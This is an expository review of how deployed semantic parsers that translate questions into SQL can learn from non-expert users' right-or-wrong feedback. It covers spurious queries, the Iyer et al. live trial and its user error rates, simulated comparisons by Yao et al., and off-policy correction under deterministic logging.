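# Improving Deployed Semantic Parsers from the Yes-or-No Feedback of Non-Expert Users

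## What a semantic parser does and what a user's yes or no can teach it

A semantic parser is a program that translates a request in ordinary language into something a machine can execute. Liang (2016), in the survey *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, distinguishes the parser, which turns the request into a formal expression, from the executor, which runs that expression and returns a result. "What is the tallest mountain in Europe?" becomes a database query, and "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow" becomes a call to the calendar's programming interface. The parser needs no facts about mountains to translate the first request correctly, and a wrong answer can come from a faulty translation or from faulty data.

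Semantic parsing goes back to the 1960s. Early systems such as LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks, and SHRDLU, which moved toy blocks on request, used handwritten rules that did not extend far beyond those narrow domains. Researchers later turned to machine learning, fitting statistical models to sentences paired with the right queries. Writing those queries requires people who know both the query language and the layout of the database. A parser already in service can also learn from its users, who see the results and can mark them right or wrong with very little effort. Most of these users could not write the queries themselves, so the feedback comes from people who know less about queries than the experts they replace.

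### One question, four queries

Take the question "papers at ACL 2016", put to a database of academic publications. ACL is the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The example comes from Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, who built a parser that translates such questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A right query, slightly simplified, looks like this:

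```
SELECT paper.paperId
FROM paper, venue
WHERE paper.venueId = venue.venueId
  AND venue.venueName = 'acl'
  AND paper.year = 2016;
```

The first line specifies what to return. The next two link each paper to the conference where it appeared, and the last two keep only papers from ACL in 2016. Running the query produces the answer, a list of papers. A query that an expert wrote or verified is called a gold query.

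A parser can get this question wrong in several ways, and the errors look very different to the user. Suppose nobody has added a paper to the database since December 2016.

| Change to the query | What the user sees | Status of the query | Likely mark from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The papers of ACL 2016 | Right | Right |
| Returns authors instead of papers | A list of names | Wrong | Wrong |
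| Leaves out the line on the year | Papers from every ACL meeting | Wrong | Right, unless the dates catch the eye |
| Asks for `year >= 2016` | The papers of ACL 2016 | Wrong, but spurious | Right |

Users can easily see that a list of names does not answer a question about papers. The query without the year is harder to catch because it returns real papers from the right conference, including some the user wanted. Iyer and colleagues use this case to illustrate how hard it is for users to judge a result of the correct type. Marking a wrong output like this one as right is called a false acceptance.

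The last row is a spurious query, meaning a wrong query that happens to return the right answer on the current data. Its answer will become wrong once the ACL 2017 papers are added. Whether a query is spurious depends on the data as well as the query. If the only ACL papers in the database were from 2016, the query without the year would be spurious too.

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, give a less obvious example. Their table lists an athlete's results by year, venue, position, event and time, and the question asks where the last first-place finish occurred. The right query takes the rows with position "1st", picks the lowest in the table and returns its venue, Thailand. Another query takes the same rows but picks the one with the longest time. It also returns Thailand, because the table holds two first-place finishes, a 400-metre race in Finland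 and a relay in Thailand, and the relay took longer. When Pasupat and Liang reshuffled the columns to make an invented table, the right query returned China and the spurious one returned Germany.

Coincidences of this kind are common. For 14,152 questions about Wikipedia tables, Pasupat and Liang's search found an average of about 25,000 queries per question that returned the known answer. Many of these were harmless variants of one another. On the questions for which they had written a correct query by hand, an average of about 3,000 queries were equivalent to it, and the rest returned the right answer by chance. Their earlier paper, *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015), had noted that this is a particular problem when the answer is a small number. If the answer is 2, for example, a query that counts the rows with some arbitrary property can easily return it.

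### What each kind of supervision costs and carries

Gold queries carry the most information, and researchers long assumed that they were the most expensive to collect. Gold answers, which pair a question with the correct result but no query, seemed cheaper. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) gives the usual reason, that people without expertise can collect gold answers.

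Liang's account of learning from answers makes the loss of information visible. The parser gives each candidate query $z$ for a question $x$ a probability $p(z \mid x)$. With a gold query, training raises the probability of that one candidate. With only a gold answer $y$, training raises the combined probability of every candidate that returns $y$:

$$\log \sum_{z \,:\, \mathrm{execute}(z) = y} p(z \mid x)$$

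Liang's example has four candidate queries with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the middle two return the right answer. The learner drops the other two and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, so the targets become 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the candidate at 0.4 is spurious, it gets a target of 0.8, and the correct query gets only 0.2.

Liang cites work that learned from answers without losing accuracy, but Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) found a loss in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*. They trained the same system twice on 3,098 questions about Freebase, a very large public database of facts, once from answers and once from gold queries. The version trained on gold queries got 63.9% of 1,639 test questions exactly right, compared with 58.8% for the version trained on answers. The version trained on answers tended to confuse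 neighbouring relations. For example, when asked which songs Justin Bieber wrote, it looked up the tracks he had recorded. Yih and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed the gain from gold queries because their databases were small, with few paths that could lead from a question to its answer by accident.

Gold answers can also take longer to collect than queries. One expert labelled 50 questions both ways, averaging 82 seconds per question to find the answers on the Freebase website and 21 seconds to build the query in a purpose-made interface, which asked for an entity, then a relation, then any filters. The answers were fully correct for 92% of the questions by browsing and 94% by query. Browsing is especially slow when a question has many answers, because listing forty items takes longer than writing the query that returns them. The exact ratio may not hold more widely, since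 it comes from a single expert working mostly on simple questions. Untrained people can also be a poor source of gold answers. The crowd workers who supplied the original answers to the same questions got only 66% fully correct, and they did worst on questions with several answers.

An approval flag, a user's mark that an output is right or wrong, takes much less work than either, since the user only has to react to what is already on the screen. Implicit feedback takes no extra work at all. If someone receives every ACL paper and then types "only the ones from 2016", the system's operators can infer that the first answer failed. *Toward Code Generation* (2021), a survey, traces an early version of this to Artzi and Zettlemoyer, who trained a parser on conversation logs that nobody had annotated. Such inferences are unreliable, however, because people also rephrase when they think of a better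 question, and a user who leaves without responding may have found what they wanted or given up.

A correction such as "only the ones from 2016" gives the system more information than the fact that the user tried again, because it includes the missing condition. But the system must understand the correction to use it, which itself requires a semantic parser. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (2019) treats this as the central difficulty.

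### Feedback on one output at a time

A user's yes or no is a form of what machine learning calls bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler who pulls one arm learns what that arm pays and nothing about the others. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, apply the term to a parser that shows only one output per question and has neither a gold query nor a gold answer.

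Gold answers and user feedback both involve checking a result, but a user judges only the one output shown. With a gold answer on file, the learner can generate two hundred candidate queries, run them all and check each result.

In Liang's example with four candidates, the parser might show the user the answer from its top candidate, which has probability 0.4. If the user truthfully says yes and the question has only one right answer, the learner gets targets of 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the same as it would from a gold answer. If the user says no, the two middle candidates, which both return that answer, drop out and the others rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. The feedback gives no reason to prefer either of the remaining two. Both may be wrong, because the parser may never have generated the right query.

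A no also doesn't show where the error is. In the query that lost its year, four of the five lines are correct, but a rejection counts against all five equally. Lawrence and Riezler give this as the reason a single mark for a whole query teaches so little. Iyer and colleagues point out that a result can also look wrong because the database is incomplete, which no change to the parser will fix.

A yes is more informative than a no, but it too covers only the output shown. It is no evidence that the parser would handle "papers at ICRA 2015". When a question is vague, a yes does not even mean that other answers are wrong, since many different lists could satisfy someone who asks for restaurants near the station. Users also say yes to questions that the parser already gets right, or seems to. There is more to learn from the parser's failures, but those produce a no, which is less informative.

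A yes-or-no flag carries at most one bit of information. Pasupat and Liang grouped the queries that gave a known answer by how they behaved on thirty invented tables, and found 1,237 groups per question on average. Singling out one of 1,237 equally likely groups takes $\log_2 1237 \approx 10.3$ bits, or more than ten perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, even when the answer is already known. To get the extra information, Pasupat and Liang asked crowd workers to answer the same question on five of the invented tables. Where this worked, it removed 92.1% of the spurious queries. For 11.3% of the questions the workers' answers eliminated every candidate, and for 9% they eliminated the right ones, partly because workers made mistakes and partly because they read the question differently once the table had changed.

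### A right-or-wrong signal without users

Attempts to train a semantic parser on a binary signal go back to *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response* (Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2010). The paper used Geoquery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, each paired with a gold query that the learner never saw. The learner proposed a query for a question, the database ran it, and a feedback function returned +1 if the result was correct and −1 otherwise.

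They tried two ways of using the signal. The Direct learner treats each proposed query as an example for a classifier, labelled good or bad according to the feedback, and then uses the classifier's weights to propose the next round of queries. The Aggressive learner ignores every −1. When a query receives +1, the learner stores it as the correct translation of its question and trains the parser to score it above all alternatives. This infers much more from a yes, since it treats thousands of untried queries as wrong. Both learners repeat the cycle until a round brings nothing new.

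Clarke and colleagues trained on 250 questions and tested on another 250. The parser started from a small word list and a few weights set by hand, and answered 22.2% of the training questions correctly before any learning. On the test questions, the Direct learner reached 69.2% and the Aggressive learner 73.2%. The same model trained on the 250 gold queries reached 80.4%. Both feedback learners improved on the starting parser by far too much for the gain to be chance, but they differ by only ten test questions, too few to settle which method is better.

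Clarke and colleagues wrote that this type of supervision "requires no expertise" and that any user could supply it, but their experiment did not involve users. They ran the gold queries, stored the results and generated feedback by comparing each new result with the stored one. This simulated feedback avoids mistakes a tired or careless person might make, such as accepting a list of all ACL papers when the question asked for those from 2016. It is also available for the same question in every round, so the learner can keep proposing new queries until one succeeds, whereas a person who has marked an answer wrong has usually moved on. Spurious queries pass in both training and testing because both check only the answers. Pasupat and Liang classify the work as learning from question-answer pairs, Iyer and colleagues as learning from binary feedback, and both descriptions fit. Seven years later,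 Iyer and colleagues trained what they believed to be the first semantic parser to learn from a live system, using flags from actual people.

### Who judges, and what they judge

In this literature, a non-expert user is someone who can ask the question but cannot write or reliably read the query language. Such a user may or may not know the subject well. A computational linguist with no SQL may notice at once that a paper on the list appeared in 2014, while a database administrator who has never heard of ACL may not. Studies do not always recruit non-expert users; for example, the users in the live trial by Iyer and colleagues were graduate students in computer science.

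To judge an answer, a person needs some idea of what the right answer would look like, and people mostly ask questions because they don't have that idea. Sometimes nobody could judge an answer just by looking at it. Lawrence and Riezler, whose parser queries a map database, give the example of asking how many hotels there are in Paris. The database held 951, and no user can tell from that number alone whether it should have been 900.

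To judge a query, a person has to know what it does, though not what it returns. This is a stricter test than judging the answer. A user who approves the result of the `year >= 2016` query in December 2016 has judged the answer correctly but added a wrong query to the training data. Someone who understood the query would have rejected it. A judgment of a query also stays valid when the data changes. Yih and colleagues note that the answer to "Who does Chris Hemsworth have a baby with?" may change when new facts arrive, while the right query stays the same.

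Non-experts cannot read the query itself, so they need it translated back into plain language. Lawrence and Riezler's software turns each query into short statements that a user marks as correct or not. Marking them took users 16.4 seconds per query on average. If the translation leaves out a condition on the year, the user's judgement will not cover that condition.

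## An academic search system that sent rejected answers to a crowd worker

Lawrence and Riezler had people check a query that software had translated back into plain statements. Iyer and colleagues asked users to judge only the answer to a search such as "papers at ACL 2016". If a user rejected the answer, a freelance programmer wrote the correct SQL. The parser then trained on the programmer's queries and the queries whose answers users had approved.

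The arrangement depends on translating questions into SQL, which plenty of freelancers know. Most earlier database parsers used logical languages such as lambda calculus, which few people outside the field can write. Iyer and colleagues also wanted the questions to come from real users. A cheaper method is to have software generate questions and pay crowd workers to reword them, but the paper cites an experiment with a calendar application in which the software could not have generated 48% of the questions users asked.

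### Training a parser before anyone has asked a question

A new system has no questions from users, so Iyer and colleagues started by writing 22 templates, each pairing an English pattern with a SQL pattern and leaving gaps for the names of tables and columns. Their software fills the gaps using the layout of any database. It picks the tables, finds the shortest chain of links between them and writes the conditions that join them. The resulting SQL always runs, but the English is clumsy. For example, from a database with tables for authors, papers and datasets, one template produces "Get all author having dataset as DATASET_TYPE", paired with a query that joins authors to datasets through papers.

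A second program generates more examples from these. It replaces a random word in a question, other than a name or a common word such as "the", with a substitute from the Paraphrase Database, a public collection of more than 220 million pairs of phrases with similar meanings. For the live trial, this expanded 640 template examples to 1,746.

The system also replaces the names in a question with their types before parsing it. A search engine compares stretches of the question, longest first, with every name in the database. It tolerates small differences, so "Donald Knuth" matches "Donald E. Knuth". If the search engine recognises the names, "papers at ACL 2016" and "papers at ICRA 2015" become the same string, and a pair collected for one also covers the other.

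The parser is a neural network that reads the question $x$ and writes the query $z$ one token at a time, a token being a keyword, a name or a symbol. The probability of a whole query is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{i-1}, x)$$

Training raises this product for every pair in the training set. When trained on full sets of gold queries, the network correctly answered 82.5% of the test questions in GEO880, the US geography set that Clarke and colleagues also used, and 79.2% of those in ATIS, a set of questions to a flight booking system. The best earlier systems, most of which wrote logical forms instead of SQL, reached about 91% on both.

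### One round of the loop

Once the first parser exists, the system repeats the same steps:

1. Add paraphrases to the training set and train the parser on the result.
2. Put the parser online. For each new question $x$ it writes a query $z$, the database runs the query, and the user sees the result.
3. If the user marks the result as right, add the pair $(x, z)$ to the training set.
4. If the user marks it as wrong, have the programmer write the correct query $\hat{z}$ and add $(x, \hat{z})$.
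5. After a batch of questions, return to the first step.

The system gives user-approved pairs the same weight in training as pairs the programmer wrote, and it never removes a pair from the training set. The paraphrasing program also rewords the question in every added pair, so a wrongly approved query returns in the next round with several versions of its question.

### What the users saw

A user who asks for papers and gets a list of papers has little evidence for judging whether the list is correct. Iyer's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Learning to Map Natural Language to General Purpose Source Code*, contrasts such users with software developers, who can read and repair generated code. Someone who sees only the output needs the code to be exactly right from the start. The interface therefore offered two aids.

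Type highlighting showed which names the system had recognised in the question and what type it had assigned to each, such as author for Michael I. Jordan and venue for ICRA. This helped because the search engine could easily match a name to the wrong table, as the database held noisy tables of keywords and datasets that software had extracted from the papers.

The other aid showed a different question that led to the same query. For example, if the parser drops the year from "papers at ACL 2016" and the training set already pairs the yearless query with a question such as "papers at ACL", the user sees that question and can notice that the year is missing. The aid appears only when the training set contains a matching query, so it is missing for queries of a new shape. If an earlier user approved the yearless query for a question that mentioned a year, the training set also holds that faulty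 pair, and the aid could mislead the next user by presenting its question as a faithful rewording.

Users chose among five options:

| Option | What it was meant to report | How the trial treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The result is satisfactory | Query counts as right |
| Incomplete Result | The query is right, but the database lacks data | Query counts as right |
| Wrong Types | The system misread a name | Query counts as wrong |
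| Wrong Result | The result is identifiably wrong | Query counts as wrong |
| Can't Tell | The user is unsure | Query does not count as right |

"Incomplete Result" is a hard label to use correctly without seeing the query. When a list is missing papers, the user must decide whether the cause is gaps in the data or an extra condition in the SQL, and the two can look identical on the screen. The choice matters because "Incomplete Result" puts the query into the training set, while "Wrong Result" sends the question to the programmer.

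### Three stages with thirty graduate students

Iyer and colleagues ran the loop for three stages. In each stage they recruited 10 new users, all computer science graduate students, and asked each to put at least 10 questions to the system and judge the results. The programmer, a freelancer from the online marketplace Upwork, had passed a short SQL test and could check queries by running them on the database.

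| Stage | What the parser had trained on | Answers marked Correct or Incomplete Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Templates and paraphrases only | 25% |
| 2 | The same, plus the questions from stage 1 | 53.7% |
| 3 | The same, plus the questions from stage 2 | 63.5% |

The questions did not get easier, since the correct queries had about the same average length and used about the same number of tables in each stage. The jump from 25% to 53.7% is far too large to be due to chance. The next rise, of ten points, is less certain. If stage 2 had about as many questions as stage 3, that rise is roughly 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten.

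The trial included no control parser retrained on the programmer's queries alone, on queries for a random selection of questions, or on expert queries for every question, so the rise from 25% to 63.5% cannot be credited to the flags in particular. Any method that added real questions with mostly correct queries would probably have improved a parser trained only on templates. By the end of stage 1, the programmer had written the queries in about three quarters of the new pairs. By the end of stage 2, that share was about 61%, assuming the stages were of equal size.

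The accuracy figures also come from the same user marks that decided what went into the training set. If users become easier to please, or the parser gets better at producing answers that look plausible, accuracy measured this way rises even if the queries don't improve. Iyer and colleagues compared the marks with the correctness of the queries only for the last stage. The trial ended there, so the marks from that stage trained no deployed parser. The second and third parsers were trained on marks from the earlier stages, for which the paper reports no error rates. Wrong queries were more common in those stages, so users had more chances to approve one by mistake.

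A later test measured accuracy without relying on the users' marks. Iyer and colleagues combined the questions from the trial with others from crowd workers into a set of 816, each with a SQL query, called SCHOLAR. Trained on 600 of them, the parser answered 67% of the remaining 216 correctly. A much simpler method, which finds the most similar training question and reuses its query, got 52.75%, so many of these questions must closely resemble one another. About 15% of the parser's queries failed to run. Queries that ran but gave wrong results often ignored part of the question, such as "top" or "cited by both". Users can easily miss these errors, because a list of an author's papers looks much the same whether or not it contains only the top ones.

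### How often the users were wrong

Iyer and colleagues report that, in the last stage, users marked 6.1% of the correct queries as wrong and 6.3% of the incorrect ones as right. They also report that 22.3% of the generated queries did not run. They consider the users' feedback good enough for the parser to improve with use.

The paper does not give the counts behind these percentages, which are hard to interpret without them. Ten users asked at least ten questions each, so there were at least 100 questions. The paper reports the last stage's accuracy as 63.51%, and the only total between 100 and 200 that gives this figure is 148, with 94 approvals. That total also fits the other percentage, since 33 failed queries out of 148 is 22.3%. So the last stage very probably had 148 questions.

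How many wrong queries the users approved depends on which queries the 6.3% covers. A query that fails to run is certainly incorrect, so the natural reading of "incorrect queries" includes the 33 failures. Let $R$ be the number of correct queries. Users approved 93.9% of those and 6.3% of the rest, for 94 approvals in all:

$$0.939\,R + 0.063\,(148 - R) = 94 \;\Rightarrow\; R \approx 97$$

That leaves about 51 incorrect queries and about three wrong approvals. A user can hardly approve a query that returned nothing but an error. On that assumption, all of the wrong approvals fall on the 18 or so incorrect queries that ran, and the rate of false acceptance among answers that a user could actually be fooled by is

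$$\frac{0.063 \times 51.3}{51.3 - 33} \approx 18\%$$

There is a catch, which is that no whole numbers of queries reproduce the published percentages on this reading. They do fit if Iyer and colleagues calculated both error rates over the 115 queries that ran:

| | Marked right | Not marked right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 93 | 6 | 99 |
| Incorrect query that ran | 1 | 15 | 16 |
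| Query that did not run | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 94 | 54 | 148 |

Six out of 99 is 6.1%, one out of 16 is 6.25%, and the approvals add up to 94. The paper doesn't state this reconstruction, but it accounts for every figure, so it is the likelier reading. In that case the 6.3% is already the rate among queries that ran, and it comes from a single wrong approval. One in 16 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 30%, a range that includes the 18% from the other reading. The trial therefore can't show whether users approve wrong answers rarely or often.

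In the reconstruction, the flags spared the programmer 94 of the 148 queries, nearly all of which were correct. Of the 54 answers that users did not approve, 33 came from queries that failed to run, which the database could have reported without any user. Users themselves caught 15 incorrect queries and rejected six correct ones. Iyer and colleagues trace most of these false rejections to questions that ask for a count or another aggregate. The database was missing some papers, so the total came out too low, and the user chose "Wrong Result" when "Incomplete Result" was the right option. Such mistakes waste the programmer's time but don't put wrong queries into the training data, as false acceptances do. How fast wrong queries build up there depends on the parser's accuracy as well as on the users.

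### Perfect users and smaller batches

Iyer and colleagues simulated the loop on GEO880 and ATIS to see how it behaves without user error. They shuffled the training questions, divided them into batches and fed the batches to the system in order. A program took the user's place and compared the result of each generated query with that of the gold query. When the results differed, the system received the gold query in place of one written by the programmer.

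Accuracy rose from batch to batch on both datasets, and paraphrasing helped throughout. The templates helped in the early batches of GEO880, but their benefit shrank as real examples accumulated. They made no difference on ATIS, possibly because most flight questions involve two cities and the templates produced only questions with one type of entity. Iyer and colleagues still recommend templates for a live system, since people will not keep using one that answers nothing.

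The size of the batches had a clear effect on how many queries the expert had to write:

| Questions per batch (GEO880) | Share needing an expert query | Expert queries out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 70.2% | about 421 |
| 100 | 60.4% | about 362 |
| 50 | 54.3% | about 326 |

Smaller batches help because a parser makes the same mistakes until someone retrains it. With batches of 150, a quarter of the questions go to a parser that has seen only templates, and most of its answers are wrong. With batches of 50, that parser handles one question in twelve. This requires twelve rounds of training instead of four, but when the training set holds a few hundred examples, the extra rounds take much less work than writing a hundred SQL queries.

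Iyer and colleagues report that, with perfect feedback, the system could learn a good parser with only 55% of the data. It needed expert queries for 55% of the questions, but it also trained on the other 45%, using its own approved queries. Some of these may have been wrong despite the "perfect" feedback, because the simulated user compared results and so let spurious queries through. For example, a wrong query passes the check if both it and the gold query return nothing. In the test portions of the two sets, 2.8% of the gold queries for GEO880 and 5% of those for ATIS returned nothing.

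### Is it the flag or the correction that teaches?

Most of the learning probably comes from the programmer's queries, because they cover exactly the questions that the parser got wrong. When a user approves a query, the parser trains on something it had already ranked first. The training loss for a pair is $-\log p(z \mid x)$, so a query has more effect on training when the parser gave it a lower probability. The loss is about 0.1 for an approved query that had a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 for a correct query to which the parser had given 0.01. Approved pairs can still help, for instance by keeping the parser from unlearning what it does well, or by raising the probability of a query that came first by a narrow margin.

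Nobody has tested this with a live system, but Yao, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction*, ran the relevant conditions side by side in simulation. They used WikiSQL, a set of fairly simple questions about tables with 56,355 pairs for training. Each system started with 10%, 5% or 1% of the pairs and received the remaining questions in random order, as if from users. After every 1,000 questions the parser trained again, for more than fifty rounds. These are the conditions:

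| Condition | What goes into the training data |
|---|---|
| Full Expert | The gold query for every question |
| Binary User | The parser's own query if it returns the right answer, otherwise nothing |
| Binary User+Expert | The parser's own query if it returns the right answer, otherwise the gold query |
| Self Train | The parser's own output, without human feedback |
| MISP-NEIL | The parser's confident decisions, plus a user's choices where it is uncertain |

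Binary User follows Clarke and colleagues, and Binary User+Expert follows the loop of Iyer and colleagues. The difference between their accuracies would show what the corrections add, and the difference between Binary User and Self Train would show what the flag adds. Yao and colleagues give final accuracies only for Full Expert and their own system, MISP-NEIL, and show the rest as curves, but their written account is enough to settle some points.

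A poor parser learns little when users flag its wrong answers without correcting them. The clearest evidence comes from the systems that started with 1% of the data, or 564 pairs. Every one that learned from interaction ended far below Full Expert. Binary User also finished training in about 10 days, while the others took about 15, because most of its queries were wrong and never entered the training data. Similarly, without the programmer, three quarters of the questions in the first stage of the live trial would have added nothing to the training data.

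Binary User also did worse than MISP-NEIL from the stronger starts, which Yao and colleagues attribute mainly to spurious queries. The simulated user always judged answers correctly, so the whole loss comes from judging answers instead of queries. Real users would add to the loss by accepting some wrong answers.

Binary User+Expert has the same weakness, since it keeps any query that returns the right answer. The expert sees only the failures, so nobody corrects a spurious query in either system. Binary User+Expert differs from Full Expert only on the questions the parser answered correctly, where it stores the parser's query, which may be spurious, instead of the gold one.

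### What the comparison counts and leaves out

These experiments measure accuracy by whether the generated query matches the gold query, regardless of the result it returns. This is a fair way to expose spurious queries, but it also counts a correct query as wrong if it is written differently. Iyer and colleagues scored by results, or by users' opinions of results, so their figures can't be compared directly with those of Yao and colleagues.

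Yao and colleagues also compared the systems by the effort they require from users, but this comparison is unfair to the binary conditions. For Full Expert, they counted one unit of effort for each decision in the gold query, which makes five for one of their examples, "How many schools or teams had jalen rose?" Since they had no measure of how hard it is to check an answer, they assumed it is as hard as checking the query and counted a yes or no as the same number of units. The appeal of approval flags is that they take much less effort than this. The estimate may even be too low for a user who has to count students in a massive table, which is the case Yao and colleagues have in mind, but it is too high for one who sees authors where papers should be. Their comparison of systems after equal numbers of questions does not depend on this assumption and is more useful.

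MISP-NEIL instead asks the user about individual decisions as the parser builds a query. The parser attaches a probability to each decision. If the probability is at least 0.95, the system accepts the decision and stores it as if it were correct. Otherwise, it asks the user. In the example about Jalen Rose, a basketball player, the parser was about to search for his name in the column for schools and clubs, with a low probability. The system asked whether the question involved a condition on that column, the user said no and picked "Player" from a short list, and the parser continued. The user had to understand the question but did not need to know SQL or the answer. When none of the listed options is right, the system gives the decision a weight of zero in training. Yao and colleagues also considered a negative weight, to push the parser away from such decisions, but found that it disturbed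 training and did not fix the mistakes.

MISP-NEIL reached 77.6% on the test questions when it started from 10% of the data and 76.1% when it started from 5%, compared with 79.4% for Full Expert. Yao and colleagues report that it used less than a tenth as many annotations as Full Expert, and it asked the user at most once for most questions. These results support the idea that a person who doesn't know SQL can provide much of what the hired programmer did, as long as the system asks about the right part of the query.

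MISP-NEIL still takes some wrong output for gold, namely any mistake that the parser makes with high confidence. Yao and colleagues derive a limit on the damage. Let $J$ be the expected number of wrong decisions in a query when each decision starts from a correct beginning, $T$ the number of decisions, and $\bar{e}$ the probability, averaged over the training rounds, that the parser makes a wrong decision without asking. A parser trained on gold queries has $J = T\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the lowest error rate that the model can reach. For MISP-NEIL,

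$$J \le T\epsilon' + 2T^2\,\bar{e} + c$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the corresponding error rate on the data that the system collected and $c$ is a constant. The term with $\bar{e}$ arises because one confident mistake takes the rest of the query off the correct path, so that later decisions train on situations that never occur in a correct query. The chance of leaving the path grows with the number of decisions, and so does the number of decisions affected, which is why $T$ is squared. For a query with five decisions and a 1% rate of confident mistakes, the term allows up to $2 \times 25 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ additional wrong decisions per query. That is a ceiling and probably a generous one.

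The proof assumes a convex loss, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not have one. It also concerns the parser's confidence rather than a user's approval, though in both cases a wrong output enters the training data as if it were gold. A better starting parser makes fewer confident mistakes, which fits the poor results from 1% of the data. Both parsers that Yao and colleagues tried were overconfident, and more training data did not fix this.

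Spider, a dataset with more complicated queries, provides little evidence about flags. The parsers available for it did not fill in specific values such as a player's name, so their queries could not run and produced no answers to approve or reject. Yao and colleagues therefore left out the binary conditions. Only 7,377 training pairs remained after cleaning, and the systems started with 737 of them. MISP-NEIL fell further behind Full Expert than it had on WikiSQL, even with the threshold for asking raised to 0.995.

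All the users in these experiments were programs with access to the gold queries, so they made none of the mistakes people make. They also asked questions from an existing set in random order, whereas real users might ask fewer questions of the kinds the system keeps getting wrong. In the slides for their conference talk, Yao and colleagues list a more realistic test with crowd workers as future work. MISP had helped real people get better answers in a small earlier test, but the parser was not retrained on their choices.

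## How to learn from a log of feedback on an earlier system

Iyer and colleagues trained on each approved query as if an expert had written it, and so did Yao and colleagues in their Binary User condition. Lawrence and Riezler call this bandit-to-supervised conversion. It does not account for the old parser having chosen which queries users judged. Researchers in counterfactual learning, also called off-policy learning, therefore treat the stored feedback as a biased sample and try to estimate how users would have reacted to a different parser.

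Operators rarely let a live system retrain itself after every click, so they usually store the feedback. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that some users are hostile or unrepresentative, and that misleading feedback can easily make a system worse. Training offline on the stored feedback lets operators test the new version before releasing it.

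### Correcting for what the old parser chose to show

Each entry $t$ in the log holds a question $x_t$, the query $z_t$ that the old parser produced, and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For an approval flag, the reward is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The old parser is the logging policy, $\mu$, and the new one is the target policy, $\pi_w$, where $w$ stands for the weights of its network. Training should find the weights that maximise the expected reward:

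$$V(\pi_w) = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \sum_z \pi_w(z \mid x)\, r(x, z) \Big]$$

Averaging the rewards in the log estimates the expected reward of the old parser, which may be far from the new parser's. Suppose 100 people ask for "papers at ACL 2016" and the old parser picks its query at random. It shows the query without the year 80 times, which users reject, and the right query 20 times, which users approve. The average reward is 0.2. A new parser that shows the right query 80% of the time would have an expected reward of 0.8.

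Inverse propensity scoring recovers the 0.8 from the old log. The propensity is the probability with which the old parser chose the query it showed, and the method weights each reward by the new parser's probability divided by the propensity:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi_w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\, \frac{\pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(z_t \mid x_t)}$$

Each of the 20 approved entries gets a weight of $0.8 / 0.2 = 4$, so the total is 80, and dividing by the 100 entries gives 0.8. This works in general because the old parser shows query $z$ with probability $\mu(z \mid x)$ and the weight divides by the same number:

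$$\sum_z \mu(z \mid x)\, r(x,z)\, \frac{\pi_w(z \mid x)}{\mu(z \mid x)} = \sum_z \pi_w(z \mid x)\, r(x,z)$$

The cancellation works only if the old parser had some chance of showing every query the new one might show. Researchers call this condition full support or common support.

Even with full support, the estimate can vary widely from log to log. If the old parser had shown the right query only 1% of the time, each approval would carry a weight of 80. In more than a third of logs with 100 entries, the right query would never appear and the estimate would be 0. One appearance would give 0.8, and two would give 1.6, which is impossible for an approval rate. The average over many such logs would still be correct, but an operator has only one log. A common remedy is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but systematically too low.

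The correction also does not fix mistakes in the users' judgements. If nine in ten users would approve the query without the year, its expected reward is 0.9, and a perfect estimate would also be 0.9. The method estimates how often users would approve the new parser's output, which differs from how often that output is right to the extent that users misjudge it.

### Why a deployed parser has no propensities to correct with

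A parser that picks queries at random will sometimes show a user something it considers worse than its best guess, and few companies accept that. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, describe this situation in machine translation, where commercial systems avoid the risk by showing only the most probable translation. A parser that always shows its best guess likewise gives that query a propensity of 1 and every other query a propensity of 0. Dividing by 1 changes nothing, so the formula reduces to what Lawrence and colleagues call deterministic propensity matching:

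$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DPM}}(\pi_w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\, \pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)$$

In the ACL example, such a parser shows the query without the year to all 100 people. If they all reject it, the estimate is 0 for every new parser, including one that is always right. If they all approve it by mistake, the old parser scores 1, and a new parser that shows the right query 80% of the time scores only 0.2, because the right query was never shown to anyone and so has no feedback in the log.

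Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, study systems that rank products or videos. They show that inverse propensity scoring underestimates a new system's reward by exactly the amount it would earn on outputs the old system never showed, because the method counts that reward as zero. In their toy example, three items can appear in six orders. The old system always uses one order, which the new system would use only 10% of the time, so the log contains no evidence about the other 90% of the new system's outputs.

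Their solution relies on the fact that users click unpredictably even when the ranking is fixed, so items lower on the list still get some clicks. A parser that shows one answer per question lacks this source of variation. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) also treats deterministic logging as an unsolved problem, and looks for the missing information in data from other domains.

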